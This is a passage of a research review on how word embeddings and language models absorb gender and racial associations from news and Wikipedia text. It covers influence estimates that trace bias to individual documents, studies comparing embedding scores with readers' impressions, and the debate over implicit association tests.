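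In their other result, which is harder to dismiss, the WEAT score for gender ranged from −0.15 to 0.63 for the same liberal articles, depending on how they made the vectors. Leavy and colleagues report no margins of error or repeated training runs, so one new word on a list is weak evidence that the newspaper changed.

The study's biggest gap is that the researchers didn't label which articles reject a stereotype. Showing that critiques caused an association would require retraining the model without those articles and comparing it with a model trained without the same number of other articles. Leavy and colleagues conclude only that critiques "could" generate stereotypical associations.

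### More news about assault and harassment

An increase in news about assaults would put "assault" and "trauma" near "women" even if journalists only reported events. #MeToo brought many such reports. De Benedictis and colleagues searched nine British newspapers for "#MeToo" or "MeToo" from 11 October 2017 to 31 March 2018 and found 3,450 articles. They took every fifth one, removed duplicates and irrelevant items, and coded the remaining 613 by hand. Of these, 59% dealt directly with sexual harassment, assault or rape. The Guardian and its Sunday sister paper, The Observer, published 111 of the 613, which suggests that the two ran about 550 articles mentioning #MeToo in less than six months.

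Of those 111 articles, 78 were positive about #MeToo or its causes and 3 were negative. Not all 78 can be counted as critiques, because a sympathetic account of one woman's allegations is still mostly a report of harm. The solutions that articles proposed are a slightly better guide. In The Guardian and The Observer, 21 of the 111 articles (19%) called for radical change, such as rooting out sexism, compared with 8% of articles across all nine newspapers. But a critique doesn't have to propose a solution, so these figures don't give the share of critiques either.

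Dzhambazova (2020), in *The "Me Too" and "Time's Up" Movements in The Guardian*, analysed the newspaper's online coverage from October 2017 to the end of 2018, which includes all of 2018, the second year in the table. She found a largely positive attitude towards the activists and frequent calls to change the social roles of men and women. The Guardian therefore published critiques in 2018 as well as many reports of harm, and both affected the vectors.

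News reports alone may be enough to produce an unequal picture. Kang, Schroeder and Coppell (2022), in *Analysing New York Times Coverage of Sexual Abuse Over Time*, sampled 196 articles published from 1970 to 2021, excluding opinion pieces. Using ratings of how much power and agency verbs imply, they found that the articles gave female victims more of both over the decades, but still considerably less than their male attackers. The study is small and appeared in a student journal, but it is useful here because, without opinion pieces, most of the text should be news about particular cases.

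Supportive coverage can contain the same inequality. *Contextual Affective Analysis* (Field, Bhat and Tsvetkov, 2019) studied 27,602 articles from 1,576 outlets that mentioned #MeToo, using a contextual model to score people by the verbs attached to them. The articles were sympathetic towards women who had experienced harassment, but they presented men as the most powerful people, even after accusations of assault. The scores are rough, because on verbs that people had already rated, the model was right about power 69.5% of the time. Always choosing the most common answer would have been right about as often, although the model was better at recognising the rarer answers. The study also had no articles from before #MeToo for comparison, so it can't show whether the movement changed anything.

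If #MeToo strengthened gender stereotypes in embeddings generally, other tests should show it. Spliethöver and colleagues measured gender bias in American news for each year from 2010 to 2021, using vectors averaged over the different uses of each word, and found no notable change. However, such tests usually measure how strongly men are associated with careers and women with family. As the astronomy example showed, an article protesting women's exclusion from a profession should weaken that stereotype. The result is therefore weak evidence about stereotypes involving hysteria or violence.

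### Victims in life and in print

Women suffer more sexual violence than men, and an accurate newspaper would reflect this. Kang and colleagues cite a 2018 American survey in which 81% of women and 43% of men reported experiencing sexual harassment or assault in their lifetime, a ratio of about 1.9. If a newspaper wrote about women and men equally often and mentioned assaults in proportion to these figures, the PMI of "assault" would be about 0.9 (log₂ 1.9) higher for women than for men.

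The Guardian doesn't mention women and men equally often, however, which also affects PMI. Suppose that 300 of every 1,000 gendered pronouns are female, as in 2018, and that "assault" appears near 10 of the female pronouns and 10 of the male ones. Then one in 30 female pronouns has "assault" nearby, compared with one in 70 male pronouns. The gap in PMI is log₂(7/3), or about 1.2, even though "assault" appears near both equally often. With the 2009 share of 20%, the gap would be 2. Because women appear less in the rest of the newspaper, the crime reports make up a larger share of the training text about them.

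Together, the survey's ratio and the 2018 pronoun share would produce a gap of about 2.1 even with no critiques. This estimate is simplified, since the survey counts people rather than incidents and the words "women" and "men" may not follow the same pattern as pronouns, but it shows how large an association ordinary coverage could produce. Writing more about women in general should weaken their association with assault, so if that association did grow between 2009 and 2018, articles about assault must have increased even faster than other mentions of women.

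### What newspapers choose to report

Newspapers don't report violence in proportion to how often it happens. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) call the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them "reporting bias." In about a trillion words of web text, they found "murdered" 2.8 million times and "hugged" 610,000. The United States had more than 1,200 motorcycle crashes for every plane crash in 2006, but the web text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

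They offer two main reasons: people tend to leave out what readers already know or can easily guess, and prefer to write about what readers find interesting or important. The bias also differs between kinds of text, and even between newspapers.

Violence is newsworthy for both reasons. *Large scale analysis of violent death count in daily newspapers* (2020) describes research finding that newspapers under-reported every form of disease and over-represented violent or catastrophic events. IPSO, a British press regulator, says in its guidelines on reporting rape, *Beyond the Headlines* (2025), that the media favour stories about young white women and overlook several other groups, including male survivors. If so, the gap between how often women and men appear as victims is larger in newspapers than in life, and an embedding would learn that larger gap.

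Newspapers also choose which crimes to report. The End Violence Against Women Coalition (2024), a British campaign group, and the linguist Alessia Tranchese analysed twelve years of rape coverage in the British press. They found that the press mostly portrayed rape as a violent attack by a stranger, although most victims know the perpetrator. Tranchese's book *From Fritzl to #metoo* covers the same period and traces how old myths about sexual violence return in new forms. Such articles contain no critique, but a vector for "rape" learned from them would probably lie closer to "stranger" than the facts justify.

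Writers' habit of leaving out the obvious can also hide a stereotype. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Gendered Language through Latent-Variable Modeling*, Hoyle, Wolf-Sonkin and colleagues (2019) found that writers in a collection of 3.5 million books described only men as "effeminate", although people judge it a highly feminine adjective. Similarly, writers say "male nurse" to specify the gender that readers don't expect. This may help explain why "nurse" was among the 2009 action words nearest to men as well as those nearest to women.

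### Naming the victim but not the attacker

The phrase "violence against women" puts "violence" two words from "women" and doesn't mention who commits it. Campaigners, police officers and government ministers all use the phrase, and it needn't be part of an argument. The Guardian's vectors fit this explanation well, since "violence" is on the women's lists in both years and on neither of the men's. But the phrase counts for 2009 include "male violence", so some writers in the newspaper did name the attackers' sex.

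For *News Media and Violence Against Women* (2024), Mittal, Foriest and colleagues searched two collections of American news from April 2020 to March 2023 for phrases of the first kind, such as "woman attacked", "rape victim" and "stalking woman". They kept about 167,000 articles after removing unreliable outlets. In samples they checked by hand, 84% of the articles from one collection and 92% from the other were relevant. None of their example phrases mentions a man. The researchers chose their phrases from existing lists, so this doesn't show how often journalists leave out the attacker, but it does show that search phrases that don't mention him can find a great deal of such news.

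Research by Boyle, cited by De Benedictis and colleagues, also found that news media often report what a survivor of sexual violence did, wore or said, but rarely discuss the perpetrator. The End Violence Against Women Coalition's *Reporting on Rape* (2024) uses the phrase "men's violence against women", which would change the counts if journalists adopted it. IPSO also advises journalists to call perpetrators of rape "men" or "women".

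A small change of wording can therefore change an association even when the facts and the writer's opinion stay the same. "A woman was attacked near the station" pairs "attacked" only with "woman", while "A man attacked a woman near the station" pairs it with both "man" and "woman". If every crime reporter switched to the second form, attacks would become less strongly associated with women relative to men.

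But an embedding still wouldn't show who attacked whom. *Using Word Embeddings to Examine Gender Bias in Dutch Newspapers, 1950-1990* (2019) gives the choice between active and passive sentences as an example of gendered language that word embeddings don't capture. The study also gives a reason not to generalise from The Guardian. Over those four decades, bias shifted towards women in a social-democratic newspaper and two religious ones, but towards men in three liberal or conservative ones.

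### Why violence can also lean male

If embeddings generally associated women with violence, the pattern should appear in large ones trained on web text. *Gender Bias in Word Embeddings* (Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues, 2022) found nearly the opposite. It used the same GloVe vectors as the original WEAT study but tested one word at a time. A word's effect size is its WEAT association score (its mean cosine similarity to eight female words, such as "she" and "daughter", minus its mean similarity to eight male words) divided by the standard deviation of the 16 cosines.

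For each gender, the researchers collected the 1,000 most frequent words that had a statistically significant association with it and an effect size of at least 0.5, and used a program to sort them into 11 groups of similar words. One of the male groups, which they labelled "War and Violence", includes "army", "battle", "combat", "kill", "soldier" and "terror". The female groups covered topics such as beauty, fashion, cooking and health, and two consisted of pornographic or obscene words, but none was about violence.

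This doesn't directly contradict the Guardian study, because most of the words in the male group are about war. The same vectors might place "harass" or "molest" closer to women, but Caliskan and colleagues don't report on those words. "Kill" leans male, which also fits with "killer" and "stab" being on The Guardian's lists for men. The two studies also use different gender words, as one compares "women" with "men" and the other uses mostly singular words. The web vectors do rule out a general claim that embeddings associate violence with women, since the association depends on the text and the kind of violence.

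Hoyle and colleagues could distinguish between these roles because they used a program that analyses grammar. From 3.5 million books, they extracted the adjectives attached to words for women and men, and the verbs that had those words as their subject or object. Negative verbs with men as their subject often involved violence, such as "murder", "fight" and "kill", while women were "almost always the object of rape". The most characteristic negative adjectives for men included "violent", "brutal" and "abusive". For women, "battered" comes first in a short summary list, but it isn't among the 25 negative adjectives in the fuller table, which include "hysterical".

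A reader can tell from the grammar of a sentence whether "violent" describes a man or the woman he battered, but an embedding represents only how close words are to each other. In The Guardian's 2018 vectors, "violent" is among the words nearest to women and isn't on either of the men's lists. Many of the neighbouring words, such as "trauma", "coercion" and "vulnerable", suggest victims, so it would be strange to read the association with "violent" as a stereotype of women as violent.

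Hoyle and colleagues combined books of all periods and genres, so we cannot tell how many authors who wrote "battered" or "hysterical" were reporting abuse, endorsing a stereotype or criticising other writers.

### Articles that quote a prejudice to reject it

The most direct evidence about critiques in the news comes from an error in a study by Mittal and colleagues. They wanted to measure how much stigma articles about violence against women contained, for example by suggesting that a victim had lied. They calculated one average vector for words such as "disgrace" and "flaw" and another for words such as "support" and "accept", then subtracted one from the other to get a line from stigma to approval. They then calculated where each article fell on this line.

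To check the method, two of the researchers labelled 50 articles by hand. When the program found stigma, it was right 82% of the time. But it wrongly found stigma in four articles that quoted stigmatising remarks and then argued against them. The program measured how closely articles resembled stigmatising words, and the quotations increased that resemblance.

There were only four articles, and the vectors came from the contextual model BERT, so this doesn't test embeddings with one vector per word. But unlike in the Guardian study, someone had read the articles and knew which ones were critical. The error could also affect the study's main results. Left-leaning outlets generally had less stigma than right-leaning ones, but a few small clusters of progressive outlets had more than average. Outlets that often quote a prejudice to answer it would get a high stigma score even if they never endorsed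 one, but the researchers didn't test whether this explains those clusters.

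## Tracing associations back to individual documents

Comparing an embedding with the news of the same years can't show which articles produced an association, but an experiment can. One trains an embedding on the whole corpus and measures a bias score, then removes an article, trains again on the rest and measures again. Brunet and colleagues define an article's contribution as the difference:

contribution = score with the article − score without it

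If a WEAT effect size is 1.14 with the article and 1.15 without it, the article's contribution is −0.01, so it slightly weakened the association.

Repeating the experiment for every article would take too much computation, because Brunet and colleagues used 1.4 million New York Times articles from 1987 to 2007 and each would need its own training run. A single article's effect is also hard to detect, because training starts from random numbers and gives slightly different vectors each time. On this corpus, the WEAT effect size for science, the arts and gender averaged 1.14, with a standard deviation of 0.12 between runs on identical text. Most articles change the effect size by far less than 0.12.

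### Estimating the effect of an article

Brunet and colleagues estimated a document's influence, meaning how a trained model would change if that document were removed from its training text. GloVe's co-occurrence table for a corpus is the sum of the tables for its articles, so one can remove an article by subtracting its counts.

The next step is to work out how the smaller counts would change the vectors. Brunet and colleagues assume that removing an article changes only the word vectors wᵢ in GloVe's training formula, and not the neighbour vectors uⱼ or the numbers bᵢ and cⱼ. They can then update each word separately:

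new wᵢ ≈ old wᵢ − Hᵢ⁻¹ (g̃ᵢ − gᵢ)

Leaving out constants that cancel, the two ingredients are

gᵢ = Σⱼ f(Xᵢⱼ) × (wᵢ · uⱼ + bᵢ + cⱼ − log Xᵢⱼ) × uⱼ

Hᵢ = Σⱼ f(Xᵢⱼ) × uⱼuⱼᵀ

- gᵢ adds up the model's errors for word i, each multiplied by the neighbour's vector. After training, the errors roughly cancel and gᵢ is close to zero.
- g̃ᵢ is the same sum after subtracting the article's counts from the table, so the errors no longer cancel.
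- Hᵢ is a matrix that grows with the word's counts, and multiplying by its inverse, Hᵢ⁻¹, works like dividing by it. The same imbalance therefore moves a common word less than a rare one.

Suppose each vector is a single number, a word has two neighbours with u = 1, and b and c are 0. If the word occurs 200 times near one neighbour and 400 times near the other, both weights f are 1, and the best w is the average of log 200 and log 400, or 5.645. Removing an article that contains 20 of the 200 co-occurrences lowers that count to 180. The errors then add up to 0.105 and H is 2, so the estimate is 5.645 − 0.053 = 5.592. This equals the average of log 180 and log 400, which retraining would give if u, b and c stayed fixed. In practice, retraining changes u, b and c too, so the estimate is only approximate.

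The last step is to recalculate the WEAT effect size with the new vectors. The test uses only 32 words, and the program updates only those that occur in the article, so it is fast enough to run on the whole corpus. But an article that contains none of the 32 words always gets an estimate of zero, even if it affects their vectors through chains of shared neighbours.

### Reversing an association by removing 0.07% of the articles

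The New York Times test compared eight science words, such as "physics", "einstein" and "astronomy", with eight arts words, such as "poetry" and "dance". A positive score means science is closer to male words and the arts to female ones. Brunet and colleagues ranked the articles by their estimates, removed between 100 and 10,000 from either end of the ranking, and trained five new embeddings for each removal. They also used a second test and a smaller corpus from Simple English Wikipedia. In every combination of test and corpus, the estimates accounted for at least 98.5% of the variation in the retrained scores (r² ≥ 0.985).

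Removing the 1,000 articles that most increased the score (0.07% of the total) reversed the association, so science was now closer to the female words. Removing any of six random sets of 10,000 articles from the newspaper made no significant difference. The researchers also removed the 10,000 articles that most increased the GloVe score and trained word2vec on the rest. The word2vec effect size fell from 1.35 to 0.11, even though they had chosen the articles for their effect on GloVe.

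The high r² values apply to sets of articles. Each value comes from only ten sets, all from the extremes of a ranking, and the smallest newspaper sets contained 100 articles. Nobody checked the ranking of single articles by retraining, so their exact order is less certain than the high r² might suggest.

The PMI arithmetic explains why a critique can shift an association, but it is a poor way to find the documents that matter most. Brunet and colleagues also chose Wikipedia articles by how much removing them would change a score calculated directly from PMI, with negative values set to zero. Removing the ten articles that most increased this score lowered the GloVe effect by 4%, while removing the ten chosen by influence estimates lowered it by 40%.

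### A critique that weakened a stereotype

"For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky", an article about unequal pay and recognition, ranked second among the articles that most reduced the association between men and science. It lowered the effect size by an estimated 0.006, or about 0.5%. The reduction is only a twentieth of the standard deviation between training runs, but as a percentage it is about 7,000 times the article's share of the corpus.

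The female words in the test don't include "women", so the article probably affected the score through words such as "she" and "her".

The estimate is for the whole article, so it doesn't show that the criticism affected the score. Many of the other articles that lowered the score contained interviews with female doctors or scientists, which don't necessarily criticise anything. A profile of the same astronomers with no criticism in it might have had the same effect.

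The choice of test words also affected which articles were most influential. Many of these articles were about astronomy or contained "hers", and "astronomy" is the rarest science word in the test and "hers" the rarest female word. The rarer a test word was, the further its position moved when the researchers removed articles (r² = 0.828). WEAT gives every word in a set equal weight, so a few articles containing a rare word can shift the score. A similar article about women in physics would probably have ranked lower, because "physics" is more common.

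Four of the 25 articles that most reduced the stereotype score, including the one ranked first, have headlines about oestrogen or hormone therapy. Brunet and colleagues don't explain this, but the name of a large hormone therapy trial may be the reason. The trial was called HERS, short for Heart and Estrogen/progestin Replacement Study. The test words are all in lower case, even "einstein" and "nasa", so the program probably ignored capital letters and counted the trial's name as the pronoun "hers".

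The frequency of common words such as "he" can also distort gender scores. *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022) varied how often "he" occurred in a corpus while keeping "she" almost constant. When "he" was rare enough, words such as "war" and "battle" could appear more female than "hostess". Removing one article hardly changes how common "he" is, so this distortion matters more when comparing newspapers or years, such as 2009 and 2018 in The Guardian, which had different shares of female pronouns.

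### Articles with unexpected effects

The articles that most strengthened the association of men with science were mainly about male scientists and engineers, including several obituaries. But the second on the list, "Gunman in Iowa Wrote of Plans In Five Letters", was about a mass shooting. The Los Angeles Times' *Campus Gunman Left Behind Letters Telling of Murder Plans* describes the same case, in which a former University of Iowa student killed five people over an academic honour. An earlier Los Angeles Times story, *Student Shoots 4 to Death, Kills Self on Iowa Campus*, adds that he was a graduate student in physics. An article about him would naturally put "he" and "his" near "physics", which is enough to strengthen the association without expressing any view about women.

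"The Guide", a list of events on Long Island, strengthened the association of men with science and women with the arts, even though it mentions an astronomy event to be hosted by a group called Woman in Science. The researchers expected the opposite effect and don't explain the result. Events guides list many art, dance and drama events, so other entries may have put female words near words about the arts. Two or three of the 50 most influential articles seemed unrelated to the test.

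### Definitions of prejudice on Wikipedia

The formula for GloVe doesn't work for skip-gram, which learns from one word pair at a time instead of from a table of co-occurrence counts. Silva, Chopra and Gombolay (2022), in *Cross-Loss Influence Functions to Explain Deep Network Representations*, adapted influence estimates to skip-gram. They estimate each training sentence's effect on the WEAT score by calculating which way the sentence pushes the word vectors and how a push in that direction would change the score.

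Researchers trained skip-gram on about 180,000 Wikipedia sentences that express a point of view, and separately on neutral versions of the same sentences. One test measured whether names common among African Americans were closer to unpleasant words, and names common among European Americans closer to pleasant ones. In the neutral text, two of the most influential sentences for this test were definitions. One describes Islamophobia as an irrational fear or hatred of Islam and Muslims, and the other describes Jewish self-hatred as shame or hatred of one's own Jewish identity.

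Neither sentence contains any of the names in the test, but both contain "hatred", one of its unpleasant words. Silva and colleagues found that the African-American names had an average cosine similarity of 0.12 with religious terms, compared with 0.06 for the European-American names. Because the definitions put religious terms near "hatred", they could also move the African-American names closer to "hatred" through second-order association.

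A sentence calling Islamophobia irrational seems to have made a racial association worse, even though its writer was rejecting a prejudice. The astronomy article, by contrast, weakened a gender stereotype. Text that names a prejudice or an injustice can therefore move a bias score in either direction. The Wikipedia evidence is weaker, because Silva and colleagues looked for the religious link after seeing the sentences and don't report the size of each sentence's effect. When they compared their estimates with retraining, they used only artificial data points, not word embeddings.

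A sentence can also lower a bias score even though many readers would see a stereotype in it. One sentence that lowered the score linking men with mathematics was about the programming language Alice. According to that sentence, most languages are designed around computation, while Alice is designed around storytelling and so appeals more to female students. Silva and colleagues classify it as bringing women closer to mathematics. A sentence about Barack Obama returning from vacation in designer sunglasses reduced the racial score because "vacation" is one of the pleasant words.

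### Removing the slant and removing the association

The sentence pairs also come close to testing whether a writer's stance matters, since the neutral version keeps most of the content and removes the slant. The table gives the WEAT effect sizes for both sets of sentences, before and after Silva and colleagues tried to reduce them. Zero means no measured bias, and the sign shows the direction of the bias.

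| Text | Test | Original | Direction removed | Further training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a point of view | Gender and career | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| | Gender and mathematics | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| | Gender and the arts | −0.43 | −0.04 | 0.01 | −0.05 |
| | Race and pleasantness | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Neutral | Gender and career | −0.05 | −0.29 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
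| | Gender and mathematics | 0.66 | 0.16 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| | Gender and the arts | −0.82 | 0.09 | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| | Race and pleasantness | 0.55 | 0.71 | −0.07 | −0.03 |

In the original vectors, the neutral text had much less bias on the career test, more on the mathematics and arts tests, and about the same on the race test. One neutral sentence, about a man called Harris who left NASA but continued in research, links a man with science even though its wording has no slant. The study gives no margins of error for these scores, so the differences between the two texts may partly be chance. The editors were also correcting slanted wording in general, not turning critiques into endorsements.

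"Direction removed" refers to an older debiasing method by Bolukbasi and colleagues, which removes the gender direction or a similar direction for race. The method reduced gender scores that were high, but it worsened the career score in the neutral text, where that score had started near zero. It also failed on race. Silva and colleagues attribute this failure to the very short list of racial words that defined the direction.

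Their own method trains the embedding further on sentences that lower the score, or reverses the effect of sentences that raise it. For the race test, five sentences were enough to bring the score close to zero. But they used the same score to choose the sentences and to judge the result, so the improvement doesn't show that the vectors are fairer in other ways. They also found that sentences that reduce a bias are rarely neutral themselves. When they applied the career correction 1,000 times, men ended up closer to family words and women closer to career words.

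### Recent studies of larger models

Neither Brunet and colleagues nor Silva and colleagues sorted their documents into critiques, endorsements and reports of harm, or tested associations between women and sexual violence. Brunet and colleagues used "assault" and "abuse" in one test, but only as unpleasant words in a comparison of weapons with musical instruments.

More recent research mostly studies large language models and leaves the same gap. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) investigates whether a model's gender associations for 15 occupations match how often its fine-tuning data mention men and women in those occupations, but it doesn't separate mentions that endorse a stereotype from those that criticize it. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) found that removing toxic sentences before training reduced bias in a small language model more than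 removing the same number of other sentences did. Researchers could run the same comparison with critiques, but this study sorted sentences only by toxicity.

*f-INE* (2025) added instructions that were negative about Joe Biden to a model's fine-tuning data, so the stance of these documents was known. Its influence estimates ranked more than 60% of them among the top fifth of all examples. This is encouraging, but the data would also need many positive examples about Biden to show that the estimates respond to stance and not just to topic.

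Influence estimates are less reliable for a model's general behaviour than for a test with a few dozen words. Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, used standard estimates to find the training text that made a small language model produce toxic language. Removing up to 10% of the text and retraining reduced toxicity by at most 10%, whereas Brunet and colleagues reversed a WEAT score by removing 0.07% of the articles. Coalson and colleagues suggest that high-ranking documents often contained many ordinary words unrelated to toxicity. Some behaviours may also have no single source. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, searched for training examples that could explain a model's repeated answers, such as "Monarch" when asked for a random butterfly. They could trace only a small fraction of these answers to one example.

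Checking the estimates still takes a lot of computing. For *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which traced how language models learn grammar, retraining took about 5,700 hours of graphics processor time. Different methods can also give different answers, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that people could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make.

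*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest recent parallel to the problem of critiques. It tested how well various methods could find fewer than 100 unsafe examples hidden among 10,000 harmless conversations. In a harder version, the harmless data included conversations in which the reply refuses a toxic request. Like critiques, these contain objectionable words without endorsing them. LESS, a method that compares how examples would change the model during training, scored 0.63 out of 1 with an eight-billion-parameter model, but only 0.37 in the harder version. The score of WildGuard, a program trained to recognise harmful text, fell only from 0.83 to 0.82.

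Jiao and colleagues treat the high-ranking refusals as mistakes because the methods were supposed to find unsafe examples. But a refusal might make a model more likely to produce the words it contains, just as a critique can strengthen an association in a word embedding. In that case, the methods would have ranked the refusal's influence correctly, even though the text is harmless. Testing this would require removing only the refusals, retraining the model and measuring whether it became more or less toxic.

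## What an association conveys to people

Critiques can bring "women" and "hysteria" closer together in an embedding without conveying a stereotype to anyone who reads them. Someone who read a hundred articles mocking the idea of female hysteria would probably conclude that the idea is silly, but those articles could still produce a high cosine similarity between the two words.

Joseph and Morgan (2020), in *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?*, compared publicly available embeddings with surveys of people's beliefs and found that the two matched closely on average across seventeen dimensions. There can still be exceptions to an average, and a word that writers now use mostly to reject an idea would be a likely one. Surveys also record what a population believes, which may differ from what a particular newspaper tells its readers.

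### Comparing an embedding with its readers

Müller, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Associations Measured = Stereotypes Conveyed?*, tested whether readers of a text notice the associations that an embedding picks up from it. Several of them had previously measured how closely German news associated ethnic and religious groups with fear or admiration, and had written that a proper check would require people to read all 697,913 articles. For the new study, they planted a small set of sentences instead.

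The sentences came in pairs. In one pair, the first sentence mentions an Italian actor who keeps personal matters private, and the second praises some actor's "admirable" performance. Neither writer calls Italians admirable, but "Italian" and "admirable" both appear near the word "actor". In another pair, an Italian politician blames the government for an escalation, and a mayor fears an escalation of violence.

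The researchers made 347 pairs that linked Italians with admiration, 347 that linked them with fear, and 347 that did neither, as a control. They couldn't find enough fear pairs about Italians, so they took sentences about Spanish people and changed the nationality. They then deleted every other mention of Italians from the corpus, inserted one of the three sets and trained GloVe on the result. A few hundred mentions are not enough for a stable vector, so they repeated the training 100 times for each set. They scored the word for Italians with the single-word version of WEAT, where a positive score means the word is closer to admiration words than to fear words. The median score was positive for the admiration set and negative for the fear set. The control set's median fell between the two, closer to the admiration set's, and some of its scores overlapped with those of the admiration set.

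Next, 1,937 people each read 50 sentences from one of the sets. They rated how positively the sentences portrayed Italians and how much admiration and fear the sentences expressed towards them. The researchers had preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting any data. The results supported eight of the nine predictions in the article, but readers of the admiration set didn't rate their sentences as expressing less fear than readers of the control set did. The choice of set accounted for about 20% of the variation in ratings of positivity, 21% for admiration and 16% for fear. The researchers had planned for an effect of 2%.

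These effects are large, but the agreement with the embedding is less precise than they may suggest. Three sets can be ranked in only six ways, so a measure that ranked them at random would match the readers' ranking one time in six. The evidence of agreement is stronger because the readers, like the embedding, placed the control set nearer to admiration than to fear. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only the ranking, and not whether a given difference in score corresponds to a given difference in people's impressions. Also, because people read both halves of each pair, half of the sentences in the fear set contained an explicit fear word. Some readers may have rated the portrayal of Italians as negative because so much of what they had read was grim.

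The experiment is hard to apply to critiques, mainly because none of the planted sentences was one. Sentences that mentioned Italians had to be "otherwise free from evaluative language", and nobody can reject a prejudice without evaluating it. The experiment therefore shows that the text around a group's name affects GloVe and human readers similarly when the writer passes no judgement on the group. This supports using embeddings to study ordinary news, including many reports of harm.

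A test for critiques would keep the neighbouring words the same and vary the writer's stance, as in the two invented corpora about hysteria and courage. The embedding would score both versions alike, but readers would almost certainly interpret them differently. If they did, the score would fail as a measure of what this kind of text conveys. The four news articles that Mittal and colleagues' program wrongly marked as stigmatising are a small natural example, since human readers recognised them as critical.

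The researchers picked Italians because the German news portrayed them in a balanced way, and they warn that the method may not work for groups that face strongly one-sided prejudice. They suggest studying gender, for instance by planting sentences that associate men with nursing to see whether readers notice an association that contradicts a stereotype they already know. They also ask whose impressions should count. More than four in five of their readers were qualified to enter German universities, and Italian immigrants might have read the same sentences differently. Women who have experienced an assault may likewise read a crime report differently from other people.

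### From an impression to a belief

People can notice how a text portrays a group without coming to believe it. In *Priming Effects of Emotion-Based Group Stigmatization in the News*, Müller, Ludwig and Freudenthaler (2026) asked readers about their own attitudes. Each of 2,139 people in Germany read one real news article, drawn at random from 638 that mentioned Turks or Greeks. A program had scored each article by how close words related to fear or admiration were to the group's name, halving a word's weight for every 23 words of distance.

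The results clearly supported only one of the six preregistered hypotheses. After reading an article that leaned towards admiration, people rated the group slightly better on traits such as competence and warmth. The effect on admiration was marginal, and the articles had no detectable effect on fear of the group, general feelings towards it, willingness to have contact with it or results on an association test.

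Even the supported effect was tiny, with ratings improving by 0.67 points on a scale from 1 to 101 for each one-unit rise in an article's score. The researchers call this nontrivial because they calculated that almost all of the plausible range, from 0.08 to 1.34 points, was too large to be negligible. But they had defined negligible as less than a tenth of a standard deviation, or about 2.2 points, so the whole range is negligible by their own definition. The published percentages would fit a limit of 0.1 points, so the researchers may have applied the limit in the wrong units. Articles several units apart would produce a larger difference in ratings, and years of reading the same newspaper could have a larger effect than one article.

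The program ignored grammar, as an embedding does, so an article that quoted a prejudice against Turks in order to reject it would have scored as fearful. If the corpus contained many such articles, they could have hidden an effect of the other articles. The researchers suggest using large language models to score articles, since these can account for syntax.

### The dispute over human association tests

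Psychologists were debating a similar problem long before it came up for word vectors. In the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which WEAT is based on, people sort names and words by pressing keys, and two categories share each key. Many white Americans sort faster when "Black" shares a key with unpleasant words than with pleasant ones. Some researchers interpret this as a form of prejudice that people may not be aware of.

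In 2004, Hal Arkes and Philip Tetlock objected that the same result could come from knowing about a stereotype without believing it, or from shame or sympathy over how society treats Black people. They asked whether the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson would "fail" the test. Someone who has spent a lifetime fighting racism has good reason to associate Black Americans with poverty, violence and injustice, all of which are unpleasant.

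In *No Place for Nostalgia in Science*, Banaji, Nosek and Greenwald (2004) defended the Implicit Association Test but agreed that a score doesn't show that someone endorses a prejudice, in the sense of openly approving of it. They thought it made no more sense to speak of endorsing an implicit attitude than of a dog endorsing a bone. The test's website had told visitors since 1998 that many people who show an automatic preference for white people are not prejudiced in this sense.

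But they rejected the suggestion that the test detects a "mere association" with no consequences. They cited a review of 86 samples in which IAT scores predicted discrimination against social groups better than people's stated attitudes did. In individual studies, the scores had predicted unfriendliness towards Black people and discrimination against female job applicants. They argued that a score would not correlate with someone's behaviour if it reflected only knowledge of the surrounding culture.

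They also denied that one can separate the culture from the person. Children in South India learn from their culture to love very hot pickles, which infants spit out, yet the taste is their own. Similarly, the IAT "roughly detects repeated cultural pairing" of Black with bad, but once people have learned the association, it belongs to them.

Tetlock and Arkes (2004) replied in *The Implicit Prejudice Exchange* that calling someone prejudiced is a moral judgement as well as a factual one, and that psychologists have no special authority over the moral part. They complained that almost any result could count in favour of the test, because researchers took scores that matched people's stated attitudes as confirmation, and when scores didn't match, researchers concluded that people were suppressing their prejudice. Tetlock and Arkes said they would change their minds if the scores correlated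 strongly with measures of antipathy, rigidity and false belief, or were proven to predict unequal treatment of equally qualified people in jobs, housing or schools. They proposed that both sides agree on tests in advance and commit to accepting the results.

The two sides have continued to disagree about how well the IAT predicts behaviour. In *Strong Claims and Weak Evidence*, Blanton, Jaccard, Tetlock and colleagues reanalysed two influential studies and found that adding race IAT scores only slightly reduced errors in predicting behaviour. Mitchell and Tetlock (2018) later described implicit prejudice as a popular idea of little theoretical or practical value. In *The IAT Is Dead, Long Live the IAT*, Jost (2019) replied that critics had repeated the same objections for more than a decade and were wrong to say that researchers had ignored them.

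### Negative associations that come from sympathy

Two later sets of experiments tested whether thinking of a group as mistreated can produce a negative association with it, which is the part of the dispute most relevant to critiques. In 2006, Uhlmann, Brescoll and Paluck used invented groups, which nobody could already be prejudiced against. They trained people to associate one group with words such as "oppressed". On an IAT, those people then associated the group with unpleasant words, although they had learned only that its members were badly off.

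Andreychik and Gill (2012), in *Do negative implicit associations imply negative attitudes*, looked at how people explain a group's position. External explanations attribute that position to circumstances, such as discrimination, rather than to the group's character. In the first of their four studies, among people who rejected external explanations for the position of African Americans, more negative implicit associations went with more negative stated attitudes, as the standard interpretation would predict. Among people who accepted external explanations, more negative associations went with more *positive* stated attitudes.

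In the second study, an experiment, giving people external explanations caused them to form negative associations, and the strength of these associations predicted compassionate responses. In the third study, people who favoured external explanations had more negative scores if they were more prone to empathy in general. The fourth linked negative scores in such people to automatic associations with empathy. The findings of the first, third and fourth studies are correlations, so only the second provides causal evidence.

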